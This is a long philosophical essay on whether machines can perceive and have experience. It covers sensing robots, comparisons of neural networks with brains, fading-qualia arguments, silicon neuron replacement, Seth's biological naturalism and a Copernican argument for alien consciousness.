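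Robots with an electric sense show a similar range. In 2013 Frédéric Boyer and colleagues described an underwater robot that steered by simple rules linking the currents on its body to its movements. It could avoid objects, or seek out some kinds and avoid others, without a model of its surroundings. The robot resembles the box jellyfish that turns away from the dark side of its tank.

Two years later, Yang Bai, Malcolm MacIver and colleagues gave a robot a method for estimating the position, size, shape and orientation of simple rounded objects from changes in its electric field. Like electric fish, the robot moved while it sensed. At distances of up to about 20 cm, it located objects to within 1 cm and estimated their size to within about 10 per cent.

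The strength of a ball's electric image depends on *R*³*χ*, where *R* is the radius and *χ* depends on the material, so a robot that knows the distance still has to separate size from material. If it assumes *χ* = 1, the value for metal, when *χ* is really 0.8, its estimate will be the true radius times the cube root of 0.8, which is about 7 per cent too small. Mistakes about material therefore have a fairly small effect on the size estimate.

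The robot estimates the object's own size, not the strength of the signal, so it has a form of size constancy that Heinrich and Wiegrebe did not find in bats. However, its method could describe only rounded shapes, so it would have to treat a cube as rounded.

Driverless cars come closest to the full specification of mind-like perception. Many combine cameras, radar and laser range-finders in one map centred on the car. The software gives each cyclist a position, a speed and a size in metres, and can keep track of the cyclist when a van briefly hides them. These are located objects with lasting properties in a single scene. So if perception is defined by what it does, the fifth step is already true of it at a coarse grain. A critic can still say that this definition leaves something out, most obviously the item in the last row of the table.

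### A body to keep alive

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) compares animals and machines by their computing ability, their interactions with others and their agency, which is how much a system's own choices affect its survival. To measure agency, Solé and colleagues add up how far a system can be expected to stay from breaking down over some period, then calculate how much that total changes when the system's way of choosing actions changes. A shrew has high agency because it will starve within hours if it stops choosing to eat. A robot vacuum cleaner has less, because if it fails to reach its charger, someone can plug it in and it will carry on as before.

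On this measure, artificial systems are mostly high in computing ability and low in agency. Solé and colleagues point out that people can copy, pause and reset these systems without any loss to them, and that the systems' goals come from outside.

This difference is relevant if perception requires that objects matter to the perceiver, as Powell's use of "Umwelt" suggests. It's less clear why it should affect seeing a cyclist's position or size. Relying on a mechanic for repairs doesn't make a car's estimate of a cyclist's width less accurate. Every animal that perceives objects also has to keep itself alive, so the animal cases cannot show whether perceiving objects depends on having to do so.

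Solé and colleagues also describe robots controlled by living nerve cells grown in a dish. These robots have nerve cells but no animal body to feed or protect, so comparing them with ordinary robots could help show which of the shared features matter. The cultures are currently too fragile and limited for a good test of object perception.

### How researchers compare a network with a brain

A machine may do the same job as an animal in a different way, so researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a neural network and compare the activity inside each.

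One method uses the network to predict a neuron's responses to pictures. Researchers find the weighted combination of the network's units that best matches the neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then test it on the rest. A neuron doesn't respond identically each time it is shown the same picture, so no network could predict all of the variation in its responses. If 60 per cent of the variation is repeatable and the network predicts 30 per cent of the total, it has predicted half of what it could.

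In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that artificial networks that recognised objects better also tended to be better at predicting the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area in monkeys. They had selected their network for recognising objects, not for matching the brain. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, cite this and similar work on language as signs that artificial networks may be more humanlike inside than they seem.

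Another method compares the relations between pictures. Suppose we measure how different the activity is for each pair of three pictures:

| Pair of pictures | Difference in the brain | Difference in network A | Difference in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 20 | 90 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 80 | 30 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 100 | 50 |

Network A has the same pattern as the brain, although its numbers are 20 times as large and none of its units has to correspond to a particular neuron. But a match can have the wrong cause, because a network that responded only to backgrounds could also put the cat and dog close together if people mostly photograph cats and dogs indoors and cars on roads.

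More recent results have weakened the link between better performance and resemblance to the brain. In 2025 Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre reported that as networks reached or passed human accuracy, their match with primate vision levelled off on three benchmarks and in some cases fell. This suggests that systems can recognise objects very well in ways that differ from ours. It counts against the idea that networks inevitably become brainlike, but it helps the case for multiple realisation, which needs different mechanisms for the same ability.

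### Whether separately trained networks converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that large networks are converging on one way of representing the world, whatever data they learn from. They gave pictures to vision networks and the matching captions to language networks, then compared each item's nearest neighbours in the two kinds of network. For a picture of a dog, for example, they might compare the ten pictures most similar to it with the ten captions most similar to its caption.

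The overlap grew as the networks became more capable, reaching about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With ten neighbours, that means about 1.6 in common on average, whereas chance would give only about 0.1 in common if there were 1,000 pictures. The agreement is therefore well above chance but far from complete.

In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues found stronger agreement between networks that turn text into lists of numbers. They learned to translate one network's lists into another's without being told which lists stood for the same text, much as someone could line up two unlabelled maps of a country by the pattern of towns. Lining up the maps works only if the patterns are alike. The method worked across networks with different designs and training texts.

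Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner (2025) found that vision networks with different designs and training goals share a set of features, and that these shared features matched human brain scans best. This is evidence that some of the resemblance between networks and brains comes from the structure of natural images rather than from a particular design.

The main criticism is that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores simply because of their size, as Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed in 2026. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling how items in one network were paired with items in the other, to see how high the score could rise by chance. Most of the apparent overall convergence then disappeared, although networks were still significantly similar in which items they placed close together. So two networks may both place a wolf near a dog while differing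 in where they place animals as a whole relative to vehicles.

### Networks that learn to navigate

Some trained networks develop codes already known from animals. In 2020 Christopher Cueva and colleagues trained networks to keep track of direction using only the speed of turning. Some units acted like compass cells, and others shifted the signal round when the input indicated a turn, much like the ring of neurons in a fly's brain. The connections also resembled the fly's. This is stronger evidence than similar activity alone, because activity in any network that tracks direction accurately will form a ring.

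The evidence from grid cells is more disputed. A grid cell in a rat's brain fires at many places on the floor, spaced in a regular triangular pattern. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues, and separately Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, reported gridlike units in networks trained to track their position. It looked as though the task itself required a grid.

In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of networks to track position, using different settings. Most learned the task, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared, and how they were spaced, depended on choices such as the exact pattern of outputs that the researchers trained the networks to produce. Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that grids appear reliably under exactly the conditions that earlier theory predicts.

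Both sides can be right about the networks. If the theory correctly identifies which settings lead to grid patterns, it explains the results, but the networks that track position without grids still show that the task doesn't require them. To claim that networks and rats converged, researchers would need a reason for choosing those settings besides the fact that they produce grids.

### What trained networks inherit from people

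Even without such choices, two networks are rarely independent. The design of many early vision networks goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima's work around 1980, which was based on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex. Networks also tend to share training methods and much of their data. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers long used to train them, includes over 100 breeds of dog among its 1,000 categories. A network that can tell similar terriers apart has learned a distinction that matters to people but would be of little use to an octopus.

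Removing the labels doesn't remove the human influence, because people chose what to photograph. In 2025 Joséphine Raugel and colleagues trained versions of one vision network without labels, using everyday photographs, satellite images or pictures of cells. They then compared the networks with brain recordings from people looking at pictures. Larger networks and longer training improved the match, and everyday photographs produced the closest one. The resemblance to human brains therefore depended partly on training on the sort of things that humans see.

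Language is another common source, since captions describe what people notice in pictures that people chose to take. Agreement between a vision network and a language network may partly reflect these human choices. This resembles parallelism, in which lineages use the same inherited machinery, more than convergence from separate starting points. A better test would compare the categories of bats or electric fish with those of robots that learned only from their own sonar or electric sense, in places nobody had arranged for them.

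But independence matters more for some conclusions than for others. Networks trained on human data are poor evidence about whether any good perceiver must divide the world as we do. If we only want to know whether silicon can support perception, though, it doesn't matter where the machine's abilities came from, just as ancestry doesn't matter in the test for multiple realisation.

Inheritance still creates a practical problem for experimenters. A network trained on millions of human descriptions may correctly answer a question about an object's size because it has learned what people usually say about such objects. Experimenters have to use unfamiliar cases, such as an unusually small car at an unusual distance, to find out whether the network is judging size from the scene.

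### Whether computation settles the question

Polger and Shapiro argue that the analogy between minds and computer programs doesn't prove multiple realisability. The same program can run on many kinds of computer, so if minds are programs in some sense, they must be able to run on many kinds of hardware too. That argument would make all this evidence unnecessary, and Polger and Shapiro suspect the analogy is one important reason why many philosophers find multiple realisability obvious.

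One difficulty is that something can be described as a computation without being a computer. Digestion can be described as a function from undigested to digested food, but nobody thinks the stomach is a computer. Likewise, a computational model of a neuron may explain why the neuron's responses are efficient without describing how the cell produces them.

"Abstract" can mean two things. A Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised computer, is a mathematical object with endless memory, so no physical thing could be one. A real computer is abstract only in the sense that we can describe it while leaving out details. Leaving out details doesn't create multiple realisations. If water is H2O, it remains one substance when we describe it as "the stuff that fills the oceans".

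The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has tried to close the gap between animals and machines with the idea of medium independence. On this view, a computation depends only on certain differences in the medium that carries the signal, such as differences in how fast neurons fire, and not on what the medium is made of. Polger and Shapiro reply that if medium independence is defined by multiple realisability, the argument assumes what it was meant to prove. If it means only that a process responds to some physical properties and not others, then most causal processes are medium independent.

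They also reconsider Fodor's example of money. Gresham's law originally described how people spent coins that had worn down or lost metal to clipping and kept the heavier ones. The law holds for many currencies, but it exists because the physical condition of money can matter.

Perceptual errors shared by people and machines don't show that they have the same mental ability. A driverless car that gets an object's distance wrong will also get its size wrong, as a person will, but so will a surveyor's instrument.

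This is a good argument against the shortcut, but not against the fifth step itself. Polger and Shapiro allow that physical systems other than brains may compute, and that some computations may put few constraints on their materials. Hassenstein and Reichardt's motion detector, for example, needs something that can delay a signal by tens of milliseconds and multiply it by another. Slow water valves would fail at this, while an electronic chip can do it easily, so the material matters but doesn't have to be living cells.

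McGrath and Russin base their case on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, rather than on the idea that minds must be multiply realisable because they compute. They call existing deep networks the most plausible alternative realisations so far of human mental abilities, including recognising objects, speech and music. They accept that proving this for a particular network would take more detailed work.

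Among critics of multiple realisability, McGrath and Russin mainly target Bechtel and Mundale, who thought that animals sharing a mental state would also share a brain state if we described brains by what their parts do. McGrath and Russin argue that artificial networks are a problem for this view. If "prefrontal cortex" refers partly to anatomy, no chip has one. If it refers to anything that does the same job, a chip might have one, but then many materials can realise the brain state too, and identity theory would survive in name only.

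They also argue that multiple realisability doesn't make the brain irrelevant to psychology. Chess can be played with coconuts in the sand, but someone who didn't know the rules could still infer from an ordinary set that the identical small pieces in a row probably all move alike. Similarly, the wiring of a brain or network can give clues about an ability that other systems share.

Their argument concerns a different question from Polger and Shapiro's, so it cannot show that computation guarantees multiple realisability. But it makes the guarantee less important, because if a machine already performs the task, we can examine how it does so. A car that measures distance with a laser and a person who compares the views from two eyes use different methods, so they are good candidates for multiple realisations of distance perception.

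Suppose a machine copied the brain's own method, so that a chip detected motion by delaying and comparing signals exactly as a fly does, with transistors in place of cells. By the standard of the corkscrews, the fly and the chip would not count as two realisations, just as a steel and an aluminium corkscrew of the same model do not. Yet the chip would be the clearest possible evidence that the ability doesn't depend on living material. The fifth step can therefore succeed even when the two systems fail the test for multiple realisation, and an identity theorist who accepted that the chip had the mental state would have to identify that state with a mechanism that doesn't need a brain.

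## Whether experience would come with artificial perception

The last step of the argument from animal senses is that a machine with mind-like perception would have a mind, perhaps with experience. A driverless car can already keep track of where objects are in a single scene, but that doesn't show whether the car experiences anything when a cyclist comes into view. The best-known argument that silicon could support experience is based on replacing a human brain cell by cell.

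### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Cuda (1985) imagined surgeons removing the neurons of a patient called Fred one at a time. A homunculus, a tiny person who knows neurophysiology well, does the work of each missing neuron, using a device that reads and changes the states of other neurons. Cuda aimed the story at physicalists like John Searle, who rejected functionalism because it implies that a brain simulator made of water pipes would have experiences. If Fred stays conscious throughout, a system's unusual parts are not a reason to deny that it has experiences.

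Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, used silicon chips instead of homunculi to argue that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious being has the same experiences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) A system's functional organisation consists of the number of parts it has, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. The two systems must match in enough detail to behave alike in every situation, which for a brain probably means matching neuron by neuron.

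Chalmers supposes the opposite and tries to show that it leads to trouble:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of your brain, with the same functional organisation, has no experience.
2. A series of cases connects you to the copy. In each, a chip has taken over the job of one more neuron, so the organisation never changes.
3. Somewhere along the series your experience disappears, either suddenly or gradually.
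4. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron removes a whole field of experience.
5. If it fades gradually, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences but believes they are vivid.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the copy probably has experience after all.

Chalmers argues that if experience vanished suddenly, swapping one cell could switch it on and off, and no known law of nature contains a jump like that. If experience faded instead, someone halfway along the series, whom he calls Joe, would exclaim at the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game but experience only a tepid pink and a murky brown. Joe would still reason perfectly, since every chip does what the original neuron did. It would be very strange for a rational, conscious person to be wrong about almost everything they were experiencing.

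Searle had suggested that the patient might notice the loss but be unable to report it, hearing their own voice describe a red object they could no longer see. Chalmers replied that nothing in the brain could account for this awareness, because the remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and a belief as dramatic as "I'm going blind" should change what they do.

A second version of the argument concerns a copy that has experiences of the wrong kind, such as blue where you see red. If we divide the series into ten stages, at least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue. Suppose surgeons install the silicon circuit from one of these stages in your head as a backup, with a switch. Each flip of the switch changes your experience, perhaps from red to blue or back, but you notice nothing, because your organisation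 is the same either way. Chalmers originally found this even harder to accept than fading, but according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), he now thinks the fading version is stronger.

Chalmers's argument is meant for people who would not believe the all-silicon copy when it said it was conscious. In an objection reproduced on Downes.ca, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks why these people should believe Joe, who is half silicon. Chalmers can answer that conscious, rational people are generally right about their own experiences. But we know this only about people whose brains are made entirely of neurons, so the generalisation may not apply to Joe.

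Ned Block objects to the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe, because if Joe's judgements about experience are all false, his introspection has broken down. Chalmers says it hasn't, because Joe's organisation is the same as yours. According to Mogensen, Block thinks this begs the question by assuming that only organisation can determine whether something has gone wrong.

Mogensen's own reply is that experience might neither stop suddenly nor fade. Suppose that a vivid experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole *brain*. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that what produces it is still a brain, just as a heap of sand becomes less clearly a heap as we remove grains. Halfway through the replacement, there is no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a fainter one.

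This avoids both outcomes that Chalmers finds implausible. But it depends on a disputed theory of which brain activity is conscious, and implies that it could be indeterminate whether some people experience anything, which may be no easier to accept than Joe's mistakes.

Even if the argument works, it covers only systems that share the fine organisation of a conscious brain, and a driverless car does not share it. The argument would show that silicon is no obstacle to experience, but not which silicon systems have experiences.

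### What a silicon neuron would have to do

Chalmers imagined a chip that takes in electrical signals and charged atoms, computes, and sends out whatever the neuron it replaced would have sent. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that any chip could do this, because neurons affect one another in many ways besides firing.

Nitric oxide is one reason a neuron would be hard to replace with a silicon chip. Most transmitters act on receptors at the surface of a cell, but nitric oxide passes through membranes and acts on structures inside. A chip that monitored only the neuron's synapses would miss it. Seth explains in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places.

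Blood flow also affects how a neuron responds, through both the amount of blood that reaches it and the chemicals the blood carries. In the notes to *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) writes that ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Glia, the cells that support neurons, directly control a startle response in fruit flies. Seth adds that some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip has no such compounds to clear, but to duplicate these neurons it would still have to fire at the same moments.

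Some of a neuron's most important changes are slow. A neuron can alter its internal chemistry without firing any differently at the time, and then respond differently to the same signal later. Cao therefore counts a neuron's changes to itself as part of its output. We could try to simulate this chemistry inside the chip, but simulating just two interacting proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing.

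Timing is a weaker example. A signal's arrival time depends on the length of the fibre that carries it, and small differences can have large effects. But electronic signals are faster than nerve signals, so a chip can delay them to match. A process that has no fixed route or takes place throughout the cell is much harder to copy.

Chalmers anticipated part of this objection. If silicon can't duplicate what a neuron does, then no silicon copy has the same organisation as a brain, and the principle that the same organisation brings the same experience is unaffected. Cao accepts this, and says her argument concerns whether different materials can share the brain's organisation, not whether organisation determines experience. But if they can't share it, the principle is of little use to anyone hoping to build a conscious machine, because it applies only to copies that nobody can make.

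The objection leaves open what an inexact copy would experience, if anything. Godfrey-Smith points out that if the patient's behaviour changes as chips replace their neurons, we have no reason to insist that their experience stays the same. We have no reason to think it disappears either. Coffee, tiredness and age all change how a person's neurons work, but the person remains conscious. So the failure of exact replacement is good evidence that a silicon brain would not have exactly our experiences, but hardly any evidence that it would have none.

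Cao is also much less doubtful about narrow abilities than about whole minds. She is agnostic or even optimistic about systems other than brains realising a specific ability under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties matter. One of her examples of success is recognising objects in pictures. Her argument is therefore compatible with artificial perception.

### Roles and the mechanisms that fill them

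In 2025 Block gave a different reason to doubt that a chip would have experiences. His paper, summarised in SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, distinguishes the computational roles in a brain from the biological mechanisms that fill them. Lateral inhibition can illustrate the difference. In the horseshoe crab's eye, histamine fills the role of dampening neighbouring signals, but a spreadsheet that did the same subtraction could fill it too. Most theories of consciousness assume that only the roles matter. Block thinks they neglect the possibility that experience also requires the right mechanisms.

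One difficulty is that the mechanisms have roles of their own. Histamine reduces a signal by acting on a receptor protein, and we could describe that as a computation too. Block admits this but argues that at some lower level we reach something that isn't a computation. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that experience depends on what we find there. Every computer also has a level that isn't computational, and the results of its calculations don't depend on what that level is made of.

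Block's proposal is also hard to test. In every creature we know to be conscious, the roles and the biological mechanisms occur together. If we replaced some of the mechanisms and kept the roles, the person would say that nothing had changed, because what people say depends on the roles. Chalmers would take such a report as strong evidence, and Block would not. So Block's distinction leaves open the possibility that a machine could do everything a conscious animal does and feel nothing, but it gives us no reason to think that such a machine would feel nothing.

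A keynote abstract from the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, ESPP (2026), rejects the choice between role and mechanism, arguing that the two are inseparable in living, conscious beings. This fits Cao's examples, since a molecule that is both fuel and signal combines two functions that an engineer would have kept apart. Engineers do keep them apart in computers, however, so we can still ask whether a machine with only the roles would lack anything.

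### Seth's case that experience depends on life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth offers a positive reason to connect experience with biology. He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the guess. If your brain expects a cup to be 40 cm away and your eyes indicate 50 cm, the best guess is 45 cm when the expectation and the signal are equally reliable, and 48 cm when the signal is four times as reliable. Seth thinks that what we consciously perceive is the brain's best guess.

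The brain also makes predictions about the body, but usually to regulate it rather than to find out what state it is in. If the brain expects a temperature of 37 °C and the signals indicate 36 °C, it does better to keep the prediction and make the body shiver until the signals match than to conclude that the body is cold. Seth suggests that emotions and moods feel good or bad because they come from this kind of control, while visual experiences present objects in space because the predictions behind them are about what is there.

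Seth then extends this to single cells. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and its boundary, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. According to the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of systems that keep themselves going, we can also describe this self-maintenance as reducing prediction errors. If so, the predictions behind experience are continuous with the processes that keep each cell alive, and can't be separated from the material that carries them out.

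Seth's account is most convincing for feelings. It explains why hunger is unpleasant and why fear involves the heart, and it would be surprising if a system with nothing to regulate felt hunger or fear. It is much weaker for sight, since a robot can also guess how far away a cup is. Seth suggests that a basic feeling of being alive might underlie every other experience, in which case conscious sight would need a living body too, but this is a conjecture. The free energy principle is also disputed, as Seth acknowledges.

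Seth also points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather, so simulating a brain need not produce experience. The comparison is fair but can't settle the matter. Wetness is not a computation, so simulating rain doesn't produce it, but a computer that simulates addition does add. The two sides disagree about whether experience is a computation, as addition is.

Seth doesn't claim that every living thing is conscious, and leaves aside which ones are. Seth also allows that a living system not made of carbon might do the same things. On this view, today's digital systems are unlikely to become conscious just by getting smarter, but artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

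In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who ties experience to biology has to choose between two claims. The first is that computers can never do some of the things that conscious animals do. If frogs are conscious, then no computer could ever match a frog, and Schwitzgebel thinks current trends suggest otherwise. The second is that a computer could match the frog in learning, planning and every other psychological capacity and still lack experience. Consciousness would then make no psychological difference, which is possible but needs an argument.

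### A thousand other species

Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a 2026 draft, accept that exact silicon copies of neurons are probably impossible. They think that this shows only that *humanlike* experience may need a humanlike brain. Their argument for experience in other substrates begins with aliens:

1. The universe contains, over its lifetime, at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
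2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with different substrates are conscious.

Pober and Schwitzgebel call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. They define all three by behaviour alone, so the definition doesn't assume that the species is conscious.

The figure of a thousand is meant to be very cautious. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so it requires only one such species per billion galaxies. A survey of scientists that the draft cites gave a median estimate of more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. But the survey comes from a 2021 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, *The timing of evolutionary transitions suggests intelligent life is rare*. The estimates depend on how easily life and nervous systems begin, which we can't infer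 from our own existence or from convergence among animals. So the first premise is a reasonable bet, but the true number of such species could be one.

The second premise depends on what counts as substantially different. Pober and Schwitzgebel count two species as substantially different if they consist of different small molecules, such as different amino acids. The elements in our own twenty amino acids could form about 10⁵⁴ different sets of amino acids, and a partial search found thousands that seem to work about as well as ours. Life in sulphuric acid, which the clouds of Venus contain, might also use silicon alongside carbon, because silicon forms a wider range of stable compounds in the acid than in water. But the chemists the draft relies on think life with a silicon backbone is "almost certainly impossible".

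This makes the premise likely to be true, but also weak. An alien whose proteins included a few unfamiliar amino acids would count as having a different substrate, though it might still have cells, a metabolism and something like neurons. By the standard Shapiro applied to corkscrews, this difference could be more like the one between steel and aluminium than a difference in mechanism. Seth could accept that such aliens are conscious without changing his view of computers.

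The third premise rests on a principle that Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) defend at length in their draft *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. Just as astronomers assume, until they have evidence otherwise, that we are not at the centre of the universe, we should assume that we are not specially privileged among behaviourally sophisticated species in being conscious. If only 20 in a thousand such species were conscious, a species picked at random would have a 1 in 50 chance of being conscious, so we would be lucky to be one of them. If 200 were, the chance would be 1 in 5, which is not remarkable. Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore suppose that at least 200 are conscious.

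The argument's weak point is its assumption that we could have been unlucky. Someone dealt a royal flush could have had a worse hand, but nobody could have found themselves to be a creature with no experience. Conscious beings would find themselves conscious whether all thousand species had experience or only ours did. The same selection effect prevents us from concluding that intelligence evolves easily just because we exist. Our consciousness counts as luck only if we treat ourselves as a random draw from all thousand species, including any that experience nothing.

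Schwitzgebel and Pober consider a version of this problem. They define observers by behaviour because, if "observer" meant a conscious being, their principle would not bear on whether other species are conscious. That makes the principle useful, but it is not a reason to think the principle true. Someone who doubts that the aliens are conscious will also doubt that they belong in the draw.

They have another argument that doesn't depend on luck. If some sophisticated species are conscious and others aren't, we should expect the two groups to differ in some important way, such as an inability to learn flexibly, and not just in their amino acids.
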